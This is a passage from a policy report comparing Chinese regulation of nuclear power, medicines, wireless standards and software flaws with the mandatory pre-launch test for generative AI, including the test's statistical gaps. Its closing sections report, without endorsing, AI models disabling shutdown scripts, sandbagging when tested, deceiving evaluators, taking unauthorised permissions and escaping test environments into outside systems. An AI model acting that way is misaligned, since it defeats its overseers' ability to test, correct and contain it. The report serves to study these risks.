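3. Before loading fuel for the first time, it submits a final safety analysis and an emergency plan.
4. Before dismantling the plant, it applies again.

The regulator must give the technical review to an organisation that has no conflict of interest with the applicant. It must also consult other ministries and the province on construction and operating licences, and they have three months to reply. They can object, but the regulator issues the licence. In 2010 officials expected the law to pass within three years, but the NNSA finished its first draft only in 2013, and the legislature adopted the law in September 2017.

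An agency's power to license reactors can still have little effect if the state has already decided to build them. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* explains that every Chinese nuclear plant enters the national strategy before licensing begins. King and Ramana's *The China Syndrome* applies the theory of fragmented authoritarianism to the years after Fukushima. It finds that China introduced safety measures but did not always put safety first when it conflicted with energy targets or the interests of companies and local governments.

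Concern about safety stopped the inland reactors. In *The Future of Nuclear Power in China*, Hibbs (2018) reports that Beijing put off long-established plans to build most future plants inland, and suggests that it feared the public would blame the Party for a severe accident. A Chinese planning expert told him, "The more reactors we have, the greater our liability." The delay looks like a political judgement by the leadership, and it does not show that the NNSA could have refused the projects on its own.

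Responsibility for reactors themselves became much clearer, but some other responsibilities remained unclear decades after the NNSA's founding. In 2010 the IAEA found that the NNSA and the health ministry both regulated workers' exposure to radiation, with a risk of gaps and conflicting demands. By 2016 the work safety agency had taken over some of the health ministry's duties, and an IAEA team visiting an irradiation company in Beijing learned that this agency and the NNSA supervised the company without coordinating. The newness of the technology can't explain this overlap.

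The NNSA's reputation abroad rests partly on these reviews. China invited the reviewers, and the IAEA (2010) stressed that the first mission was "not an inspection, nor an audit". The 2016 team judged 30 of the 39 earlier recommendations fully dealt with, accepted three more as close enough, and left six open. In July 2025, a team of 24 returned for a complete review. Its leader, the former British chief nuclear inspector Mark Foy, called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted", according to the IAEA (2025), though the team also discussed the regulator's shortage of staff. Such teams rely on the host's documents, interviews and a few site visits, so they could miss what officials choose to hide. But they compare the regulator with published standards and return to check on progress.

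### Medicines and vaccines

Until 1998, China's health ministry shared control of medicines with a pharmaceutical administration that also managed the industry. That year the government merged their regulatory work into a State Drug Administration. It added food safety to the agency's duties in 2003 and put the agency under the health ministry in 2008. In 2013 it created a stronger China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA) with ministerial rank. In 2018 it replaced the CFDA with today's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), under the new market regulator. Provincial governments had their own interests throughout, because they supervised local drug companies and also benefited from the jobs and taxes those companies provided.

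Putting drug regulation in one agency did not make it reliable. Zheng Xiaoyu, who headed the drug regulator from 1998 to 2005, took bribes worth about 6.5 million yuan from companies that wanted approvals, and the state executed him in July 2007. In 2008, American officials linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, to dozens of deaths. A plant in Changzhou had supplied the active ingredient. It was registered as a chemical manufacturer, and neither the Chinese drug regulator nor the US Food and Drug Administration had inspected it.

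The main reforms began in 2015, when the CFDA had a backlog of about 22,000 applications, many with poor evidence. In July it told the sponsors of 1,622 applications to check their clinical trial data and withdraw any application with unreliable data. The sponsors withdrew most of the 1,622. In August the State Council issued a reform plan that raised the standard for new drugs and required makers of older generic drugs to show that their products matched the originals. The regulator raised its fees, hired more reviewers, and cut the backlog to about 4,000 by the end of 2017.

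In June 2017 the CFDA joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations agree on technical standards for medicines. Members commit to adopting its guidelines, including those on clinical trials and reports of side effects. A company that follows them can use much of the same evidence in China, Europe, Japan and the United States. Stronger Chinese companies therefore had a commercial reason to support stricter rules, which helped the regulator against weaker companies and their local protectors.

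Scandals continued in the vaccine industry. In July 2018 inspectors found that Changchun Changsheng, a large manufacturer, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Regulators imposed penalties of about 9.1 billion yuan, and the Party removed several senior officials. In June 2019 the legislature passed a separate vaccine law. It requires provincial regulators to station inspectors at vaccine companies with access to the factory, and companies cannot sell a batch until an official laboratory clears it.

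The World Health Organization (WHO) announced in 2011 that China's vaccine regulator had passed its assessment for the first time. A second team found that the regulator met or exceeded all the WHO's criteria (WHO, 2014). After tightening its standards, the WHO assessed the regulator again in July 2022. This assessment had many more indicators, according to *China's vaccine regulatory system passes WHO assessment* (2022), from CFDI, the drug regulator's inspection centre. China Daily's *WHO recognizes quality, capability of China's vaccine regulatory system* (2022) reports that China reached the second-highest of four levels.

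UN agencies buy vaccines that the WHO has prequalified, which requires the producing country to have a functional regulator. China's regulator first passed the WHO's assessment in 2011, and in 2013 a Japanese encephalitis vaccine became the first Chinese vaccine to be prequalified. Prestige mattered too. The NMPA's *Meeting held to step up preparations for NRA assessment* (2022) called the WHO assessment a task that "concerns national honor".

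China passed the WHO's assessment of its vaccine regulation in 2014, but that did not prevent the Changsheng fraud four years later. The WHO was checking whether the regulatory system worked, which cannot guarantee that every company keeps honest records. When the 2022 result came out, an assistant director-general of the WHO said it should promote confidence in regulators at that level and further reliance on them. That assessment covered only vaccines, but the WHO's *Strengthening China's medical products regulatory system* describes Chinese interest in extending the collaboration to other medicines.

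Foreign regulators also decide for themselves what evidence to accept. In February 2022, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 14 to 1 to require more trials of sintilimab, a cancer drug whose makers had tested it only in China. Their main concern was whether the results would apply to American patients. China's membership of the International Council for Harmonisation gave both countries common rules for evidence, but the FDA still decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

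### Wireless standards

In May 2003 China's standards administration issued WAPI, a compulsory security standard for wireless internet equipment. It competed with the security methods in Wi-Fi, the international technology that most manufacturers already used. A working group under the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, had drafted the standard. The office in charge of commercial encryption kept the cipher secret, at first sharing it with only eleven Chinese companies. To sell this equipment in China, foreign manufacturers would have had to work with these companies, some of which were their competitors, and show them technical details of their products.

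WAPI's supporters had a technical argument, because Wi-Fi had known security weaknesses. Foreign companies saw the WAPI requirement as a trade barrier and a threat to their intellectual property. Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China from 1 June 2004, when the requirement was due to take effect. In March the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. One of them, Wu Yi, agreed in April to suspend the requirement indefinitely. The dispute was therefore settled through trade diplomacy, although the Chinese standards bodies had considered it theirs to settle.

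China next tried to make WAPI an international standard. In March 2006 the national members of the International Organization for Standardization rejected it and approved a rival from an engineering institute based in the United States. China had kept WAPI's cipher secret until two months earlier, which made it easy for opponents to object that outsiders could not check its security.

WAPI nevertheless survived in China because every mobile phone needs MIIT's approval before sale. The ministry had refused to approve phones with Wi-Fi, and the first iPhone that a Chinese operator sold, in October 2009, came without it. That year MIIT began to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers complied, which the compulsory standard had not achieved. Testers always had access to the phones, because approved laboratories received them before they went on sale.

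TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, divided Chinese organisations more openly. A state telecommunications academy and its company, Datang, developed it with Siemens. The UN's International Telecommunication Union recognised it as one of several 3G standards in May 2000. The ministry wanted a Chinese technology that would reduce payments for foreign patents, but China's mobile operators preferred foreign standards, which had better equipment and a wider choice of phones. The United States pressed Beijing to let operators choose, and China promised in April 2004 to remain neutral between technologies.

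The government delayed 3G licences for years while Chinese companies improved TD-SCDMA, the Chinese standard. The ministry's research institute, now called CAICT, helped to organise the tests. In January 2009 MIIT assigned one standard to each of the three state operators. China Mobile, the largest and richest, had to build the TD-SCDMA network, while China Unicom and China Telecom each got a foreign standard. Every camp got something, and the weakest technology went to the company best able to bear the cost. This fits the bargaining theory well, although MIIT could impose the arrangement only because the operators belonged to the state and needed licences.

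The International Telecommunication Union recognized TD-SCDMA, but no major foreign operator built a commercial network with it. Operators in India and Japan did adopt its fourth-generation successor, TD-LTE. Chinese and foreign companies had developed that standard together within the main international standards partnership, and the foreign companies could make money from it. A Chinese standard for AI evaluation might gain acceptance in the same way, but it would be a standard for testing a product rather than building it. An AI model can run without passing any test, whereas a phone has to follow a network's standard to connect.

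### Software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system. The person who finds it can either help the developer fix it or keep it for an attack, so people need to trust whoever collects the reports.

China had two national databases of software flaws before 2021. An MSS evaluation centre runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), and CNCERT runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). MIIT lost control of the CNVD when CNCERT moved to the CAC in 2018, and got its own reporting channel three years later. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes the rules that the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security and MIIT jointly issued in July 2021, which took effect that September.

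Under these rules, companies that supply network products in China must report flaws to MIIT. SoS-VO's *The Emergence of Security Flaws as a 'National Resource' in China* gives the deadline as 48 hours after discovery. The rules didn't close the older databases, so China now had three collections of reports even though three agencies had agreed on one legal text. This could have happened because ministries were protecting their own systems or because leaders wanted several sources of information, but the public record doesn't show which.

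Chinese teams dominated international hacking contests, in which organisers pay for newly found flaws, until China stopped them from competing abroad in 2018, according to the Atlantic Council. This limited where researchers could take their discoveries even before the 2021 rules gave officials early access to them. Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024) reports that submissions to the national database include working code that demonstrates the flaw, and that rewards rise with the quality of the information.

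MIIT soon showed that it would enforce its claim. In November 2021, Alibaba Cloud's researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and reported it privately to the American foundation that maintained it, as security researchers normally do. In December, MIIT suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly informed the ministry. The penalty was mild, but other companies could see that they had to tell the ministry as well as the developer.

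The MSS did not sign the 2021 rules, but its role has damaged foreign trust the most. Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a 2017 analysis by a security company, found that the CNNVD usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, except for the most dangerous ones. The company concluded that the MSS was probably checking whether it could use those flaws before the database published them. Decipher's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* reports that Cary and Del Rosso later found that the 2021 rules gave the MSS access to flaws that earlier rules had not captured. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, which covers the same research, went further and stated that the information reaches state-sponsored hackers.

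Much of this evidence is indirect. Recorded Future inferred the MSS's purpose from patterns of publication, and both it and Intrinsec sell security services. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, although US law does not require every software supplier to report new flaws to the government within two days. Foreign companies still have reason to be cautious when an intelligence service belongs to the reporting system and outsiders cannot see how it uses the reports.

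Decipher reports that at least some foreign companies doing business in China comply with the rules. One company that sent flaws to MIIT's database said that it received no reports in return of flaws others had found in its products. It also saw a "significant decrease" in flaws reported to it from China. This is one company's experience and may not be typical. Intrinsec found fewer submissions to the CNVD and less transparent data at the CNNVD, which suggests that outsiders may also be learning less from the public databases. Chinese agencies gained access and legal power under the 2021 rules but lost credibility abroad.

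### Which lessons apply to AI

Four chosen cases can suggest how bargaining among Chinese agencies affects outcomes, but they can't show how often a particular outcome occurs. All four are prominent, and quieter disputes that officials settled easily, or never settled, would leave fewer records. The cases differ in a few features that seem to have affected the results, and frontier AI shares only some of those features.

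| Feature | Nuclear power | Medicines | Wireless | Software flaws | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place to inspect | Power plant | Factory | Testing laboratory | Seldom relevant | Data centre, which reveals little about a model's abilities |
| Identifiable product | Reactor | Drug or vaccine batch | Phone or network device | Individual flaw | Model version, which users can alter if its weights are open |
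| International body | IAEA reviews the regulator | WHO reviews the vaccine regulator; ICH sets standards | Standards bodies vote on technology | None with a similar role | No established equivalent of the IAEA or WHO reviews |
| Visible disaster | Fukushima | Heparin and false vaccine records | None | Large cyberattacks, often hard to trace | Incidents so far, without a disaster of Fukushima's kind |

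Nuclear inspectors can visit a control room and vaccine inspectors can take samples from a production line, but AI evaluators need access to the model itself, preferably with its safeguards removed for some tests. A company could provide this access over a network, which may make a visit unnecessary, but the evaluator would need to know that the company will release the same model it supplied for testing. An official laboratory can keep a sample of a vaccine batch and compare it later. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a secure record of the exact weights, but that record would no longer describe the model after the developer or a user had trained it further.

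AI models are also developed faster than reactors. A reactor takes years to build, and the law divides the process into stages at which the NNSA can intervene. Even the three months that other ministries have to comment would be a long wait for an AI company that releases several models a year. Rules for AI would need short deadlines or tests that begin during development. If five agencies had to be consulted each time, companies would have a strong argument for making the tests voluntary.

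Fukushima shows that a disaster abroad can change Chinese policy. The State Council acted within five days, partly because it could see which plants might face similar dangers. An AI accident abroad could have the same effect if Chinese leaders believed their own models shared the fault. The NDRC's calls for cooperation after the AI incidents of 2026 were a much weaker response. A disaster may also lead to the wrong kind of control. After a serious AI-aided cyberattack, for example, leaders might give more work to the MSS, the agency that foreigners are least likely to trust.

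International review helped the nuclear and vaccine regulators because China wanted to sell abroad. Vaccine companies needed a recognised regulator to sell to UN agencies, and the nuclear industry wanted to export reactors. Chinese AI developers face little comparable pressure, since people abroad can download their open models without a certificate. Foreign governments or large customers could create such pressure by asking for independent test results before they buy. Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to want an evaluator with a good reputation, as the stronger drug companies did after 2015.

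## The mandatory test before a public launch

Through the CAC's filing process, China requires companies to test AI services that they offer to the public, and the legal texts give regulators real power over those services. But the test mostly checks for forbidden content, and a developer may be able to publish a powerful model without taking it. Adding extreme risks to the test therefore might not cover every new model.

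### From training data to launch

The main legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public, including through a programming interface. Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, but a general chatbot that answers questions about news and history clearly fits it.

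Suppose a company in Hangzhou is building such a chatbot. Its obligations start with the training data. Under the national standard for these assessments, the company must sample each source before collecting from it and exclude the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It samples the data again after collection.

The company also enters its algorithm in a registry that the CAC set up under the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. It reports what the service does, what type of algorithm it uses and its own assessment of the algorithm. The rules let companies register up to ten working days after a service starts, so registration alone would not delay a launch.

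The security assessment takes more work. The company writes banks of test questions, runs the model on them, scores the answers and prepares a report. In practice, it submits the report and supporting documents to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there examine the file and can question the model through a test account. They then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. The company launches the chatbot after the CAC accepts the filing.

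Much of this sequence comes from the CAC's practice. Article 17 does not state that the assessment must come before the launch, mention provincial offices or give the CAC a deadline, and it leaves the details to "relevant state provisions". A filing is also weaker in Chinese law than a licence. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a licence through its own rules. Consistent with this limit, Article 23 of the Measures requires providers to obtain any permit required by a law or administrative regulation, but creates no new one. The CAC therefore runs something close to a licensing system with the legal basis of a registration.

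The regulators' powers are clearer once the chatbot is running. Under Article 19, the company must cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide technical help. Under Article 21, if no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. This binding authority covers the service but not copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

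Updates receive less outside attention. The standard calls for the company to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update but does not define "important". A company that improves its model every few weeks can therefore decide for itself which versions need another full test.

### The question banks and pass marks

TC260, the standards committee that takes direction from the CAC, published the first detailed version of the test in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. That version already covered training data, the model itself and safety measures (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, archived translation, AGORA). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2025).

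The "T" in the number marks it as a recommended standard, and the State Administration for Market Regulation lists it as one. A company does not break the law merely by using another method. But the introduction links the standard to filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it gives the CAC a reason to question its application. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

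The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and damaging the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

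| Part of the test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
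| Training data, for each type such as text or images | – | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable in the first check and 98% in the second |

The 2,000-question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company chooses how to divide the remaining 870. The company must update the banks at least once a month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

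The second and third tests reward opposite tendencies. A very cautious chatbot would easily pass the refusal test but fail the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and about gender, age, occupation and health. Regulators evidently want chatbots to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid them.

The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any other software has processed it, so a company cannot pass by adding a filter to an unsafe model. This rule would also suit a test for dangerous abilities.

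The list of risks suits that purpose less well. It does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for a nerve agent would probably count as endangering national security or someone's health, or as other content that the law prohibits, but the company could meet every minimum without asking any questions about nerve agents. The scorer also checks whether an answer contains something forbidden, not whether the model gives a person practical help they could not easily get elsewhere.

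### Why a pass reveals little about rare dangers

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to catch common failures. If a model gave unacceptable answers to 12% of the questions in a very large bank, it would have about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or better on a random sample of that size. The test is reasonable for a regulator worried about a chatbot that often produces forbidden content.

It works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 prompts, and that each prompt is an independent trial. The chance that it gives none in 1,000 prompts is:

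(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905, or about 90%.

The evaluator would therefore miss the danger nine times in ten, and would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model passes all 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the model could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers if users sent a million prompts of the same kind.

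The combined score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, of which 20 concern disclosure of trade secrets, and the model fails all 20. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If the model answered everything else acceptably, it would score about 99%, above the 90% pass mark for the whole sample. A separate pass mark for each risk would expose the failure.

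The company also writes the questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and its procedure for testing output does not call for new questions. A good score may then show only that the model has learned those questions. Real attackers try many wordings, keep the ones that work and share them, rather than picking prompts at random.

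These statistical limits don't make the Chinese test unusually bad, because they apply to any evaluation that samples a fixed set of questions. Content regulators can tolerate a few bad answers because they can order corrections later, but a pathogen recipe can do harm if a model reveals it even once.

### The seven signatories

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the draft Measures alone in April 2023, and six other regulators joined it in issuing the final version that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They were the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the national police, the education ministry and the broadcasting administration. The CAC's order issuing the Measures lists the heads of all seven agencies.

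China's Legislation Law calls for departments to issue a rule jointly, or refer it to the State Council, when its subject falls within the powers of more than one of them. The seven signatures are therefore good evidence that the agencies' responsibilities overlap, but weaker evidence that the CAC had to negotiate hard for the other six agencies' consent.

The content of the Interim Measures is better evidence of bargaining. Article 2 leaves existing rules on news, publishing, film, television and artistic creation in force, which protects the regulators of those fields. Article 16 requires each department to supervise generative AI "based on their respective duties". It lists eight fields of regulation, including press and publication, although the press regulator did not sign. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, domestic chips and shared computing resources, all of which matter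 to the economic agencies. We would expect these provisions if each department had made sure that the CAC's new rules did not reduce its powers. But they would also be a sensible way to regulate a technology that many industries use, so they do not prove that the departments fought over the draft.

The rules do not say whose opinion prevails when agencies disagree about a dangerous model. If MIIT's engineers considered a model safe and the police did not, both could cite Article 16. Neither the MSS, which has expertise in cyberattacks, nor the health ministry, which has expertise in infectious disease, signed the rules.

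Participation in the technical standard was wider, with about 40 organisations drafting GB/T 45654-2025. MIIT's electronics standardisation institute is listed first, but CAICT, the MIIT institute that runs the Fangsheng testing platform, is absent. The other drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, CNCERT, several universities, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Developers therefore helped to design the test they have to pass. They know how models work, but they also have an interest in a test that does not delay them.

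### What escapes the test

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Our Hangzhou company could train a much stronger model than its chatbot and let its own engineers use it for a year, and the Measures would not apply. The Measures would also not apply if it tested autonomous agents in its laboratory or sold the service only abroad. These exemptions make sense for controlling what the Chinese public reads, but they leave a large gap in preventing loss of control, because an agent can escape or attack other computers while its developer is still testing it.

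Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because the Measures never mention it. They regulate the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public", and Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers such a service, directly or through a programming interface. Weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, so on the most natural reading, the provider is the person who downloads them and runs a public chatbot, not the developer who uploaded them. One could object that the developer knowingly supplies the essential part of many public services. The Measures do not expressly exempt open models, so a regulator could try to stretch the definition to cover the developer.

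Several Chinese specialists accept the narrower reading, including Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of two unofficial proposals for an AI law, and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. Zhang and Wu are also listed as drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, so they know the system first-hand. An article they co-wrote in *Science*, as summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes Chinese regulation as aimed at service providers, with exemptions for research and for releasing open models. They consider this arrangement good for innovation but warn of "extreme risks" from misuse of open models and recommend more caution with frontier systems.

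The gap may be smaller in practice for well-known developers. A company that publishes weights often offers the same model as a chatbot, and it has to file for the chatbot. But the Measures don't require it to wait for the CAC before uploading the weights.

### The AI clause and the opinions on agents

Two later texts mention AI risks more directly. On 28 October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add Article 20, on AI. In it, the state promises to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. According to *AI Safety in China*, the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding duties for developers.

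Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes a more favourable view in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), calling the new AI provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. The two views are compatible. A ministry's rule generally needs a basis in a law or a State Council decision before it can impose new duties. Article 20 may help to provide that basis, but developers have no new duties until a ministry writes such a rule.

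In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents, which commentators described differently. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* predicts that sensitive industries will face filing requirements, tests and product recalls. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the document "high-level opinions", while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "guidelines". In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui treats it as a supporting document for the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy, to be followed by legislation.

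The text supports the more modest descriptions. Point 11 mentions filing, testing and recalls, but officials are to apply them "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". It relies on powers that regulators have or may get elsewhere, and specifies no particular test, pass mark or penalty. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) likewise presents the document as a way to carry out the State Council's plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

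The opinions still show where regulation may go. They call for research on how to test agents' security and for a system to evaluate it. They also support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, and call for testing bodies to recognise each other's results. If agencies adopted this last proposal, CAICT and a laboratory under another ministry would no longer need to repeat each other's tests. Both the opinions and the CAC official list loss of control alongside everyday problems such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

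Regulators could miss extreme risks because of how they choose which agents to test. They are to grade agents by where people use them and what effects the agents may have. An agent that approves loans would get close attention, while one for office work would mostly need its maker's assessment. Yet both could run on the same frontier model, and the office agent might be just as able to write malicious code.

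According to Geopolitechs, one reason for this emphasis is that many Chinese experts think Western accounts of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can always cap computing power, restrict access or shut the system down. That would support the explanation that Beijing's priorities, more than quarrels between ministries, have kept extreme risks out of the compulsory test. Such limits are useful but do not always hold. Three months after the opinions appeared, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

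### Plans for an AI law

China has no comprehensive national AI law. In its May 2026 legislative plan, the State Council called for faster work on one. The legislature was more cautious. According to Legal Daily, its plan for the year listed AI among the subjects on which the relevant bodies should do research and prepare drafts, with formal review to follow if circumstances allowed.

On 3 November the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster progress on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also said the government would develop safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, which would include training and internal use, two stages the Interim Measures leave out. But Wang gave no date and did not say whether an agency would be able to stop a release. Three days later the legislature ended a session at which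 it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those adopted. At the same session, the legislature removed Li Lecheng as the minister in charge of MIIT, one of the agencies with the most at stake in the drafting.

Scholars in the Legal Daily interview disagree more about what a law should do first than about whether to have one. Zhi wants it to emphasize innovation and remove obstacles to using data, but also recommends moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher law at a suitable time, to give them more authority. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, would focus on the overall framework, including who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. Ministries would have the most reason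 to contest those provisions.

Cities and provinces may experiment in the meantime. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook (Liaowang), describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for more forward-looking national safety rules. Local rules could show whether companies will accept a new kind of test. But they are a poor way to control frontier models, because a developer can move elsewhere and its weights are available nationwide as soon as it publishes them.

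### Could the CAC extend the test to extreme risks?

Companies already know how to prepare a filing, the CAC can already hold up a public service, and TC260 can revise a recommended standard without waiting for the legislature. TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to the 31 risks and require a few hundred questions on them, and the CAC could then ask for the results with the next filing. If the CAC wanted only to check that public chatbots refuse obvious requests for help with weapons, it could probably start within a year or two. TC260-003 took 21 months to become a national standard in force, and this would be a smaller change.

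Stopping the release of a dangerous model would take new law. First, the duty to test would have to apply to the model itself, so that it covered open weights and, for the most capable systems, internal use. Revising a standard to stretch the word "service" that far would invite legal challenges and confusion. Second, an agency would need express power to withhold permission. Since a ministry cannot create a licence, that power would have to come from a law or from the State Council. The State Council would be faster, because it can create a licence by its own decision and put it into a law or regulation afterwards, whereas the Nuclear Safety Law took seven years to get through the legislature.

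The new rules would also have to name the agency that makes the final decision and set a deadline for that decision. The nuclear law, which leaves the final decision to the regulator, is a possible model. Without a similar clause, a frontier test might need the agreement of all seven signatories as well as the health and security ministries.

The pass marks would also have to change. A 95% refusal rate still allows a model to answer one dangerous question in twenty. For weapons, an evaluator would first want to know what the model can do with its safeguards removed, which takes specialists and sandbox tests as well as a question bank. Software could screen most of the answers, but people would have to check the worrying ones. At two minutes each, 30,000 answers would take one full-time reader 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks, compared with about 33 hours for the existing sample of 1,000.

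The test would not need a very large staff. Suppose Chinese developers release 20 frontier models a year and a team of ten needs six weeks to examine each one. That is 1,200 person-weeks of work, or about 27 people working 45 weeks a year. These figures are illustrative, but even several times as many people would be a small staff compared with the 600 at the nuclear regulator's technical centre in 2016. Finding people who understand frontier models and also pathogens, nuclear materials or cyberattacks would be harder. Many likely candidates work for developers, universities, the security services or the Shanghai AI Lab, and the CAC cannot simply order their employers to lend them.

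## Standards and frameworks for extreme risks

TC260, the standards committee guided by the CAC, has described many of the dangers that the filing test leaves out. Its AI Safety Governance Framework has covered weapons and loss of control since version 1.0 in September 2024. Version 3.0, from September 2026, discusses models that deceive their testers or break out of a sandbox. No version requires developers to run tests, but TC260 turns parts of the framework into standards, which regulators can make binding.

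### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, at the annual cybersecurity week in Guangzhou. The framework dealt briefly with extreme risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the risks from using AI included helping malicious people gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The most distant scenario was an AI that became self-aware and escaped human control. Even so, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the document as China's first AI safety framework with a substantial treatment of frontier risks.

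Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and covered the same dangers at greater length. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. Version 2.0 warns that knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons could escape control, and that terrorists might get it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. "Control" here refers to control over dangerous knowledge, not people's ability to stop an AI system.

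TC260's main remedy was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This could make a model less useful to a terrorist, but it does little about the retrieval problem, because a user can connect a model to documents that its developer never saw. If the weights are open, the user can also train the missing knowledge back in. Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models, including the risk that criminals could adapt them into "malicious models". The countermeasure was only a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, and Sheehan and Singer found it unsatisfying.

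A new appendix addressed loss of control over AI itself by calling for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposing circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab considered the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. A shutdown switch is a sensible precaution for a company that runs a model on its own computers, but no single switch can shut down all the copies of an open model.

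Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely. It recommended an AI safety assessment system and encouraged regulators in fields such as finance or health to adapt the grading to their sectors. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and asks whether people will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of this process.

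According to the main text, a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that recognised they were in a test and deliberately performed worse. In some reported cases, a model trying to raise its test score escaped its isolated environment and broke into real outside systems. That last description fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although TC260 names no company.

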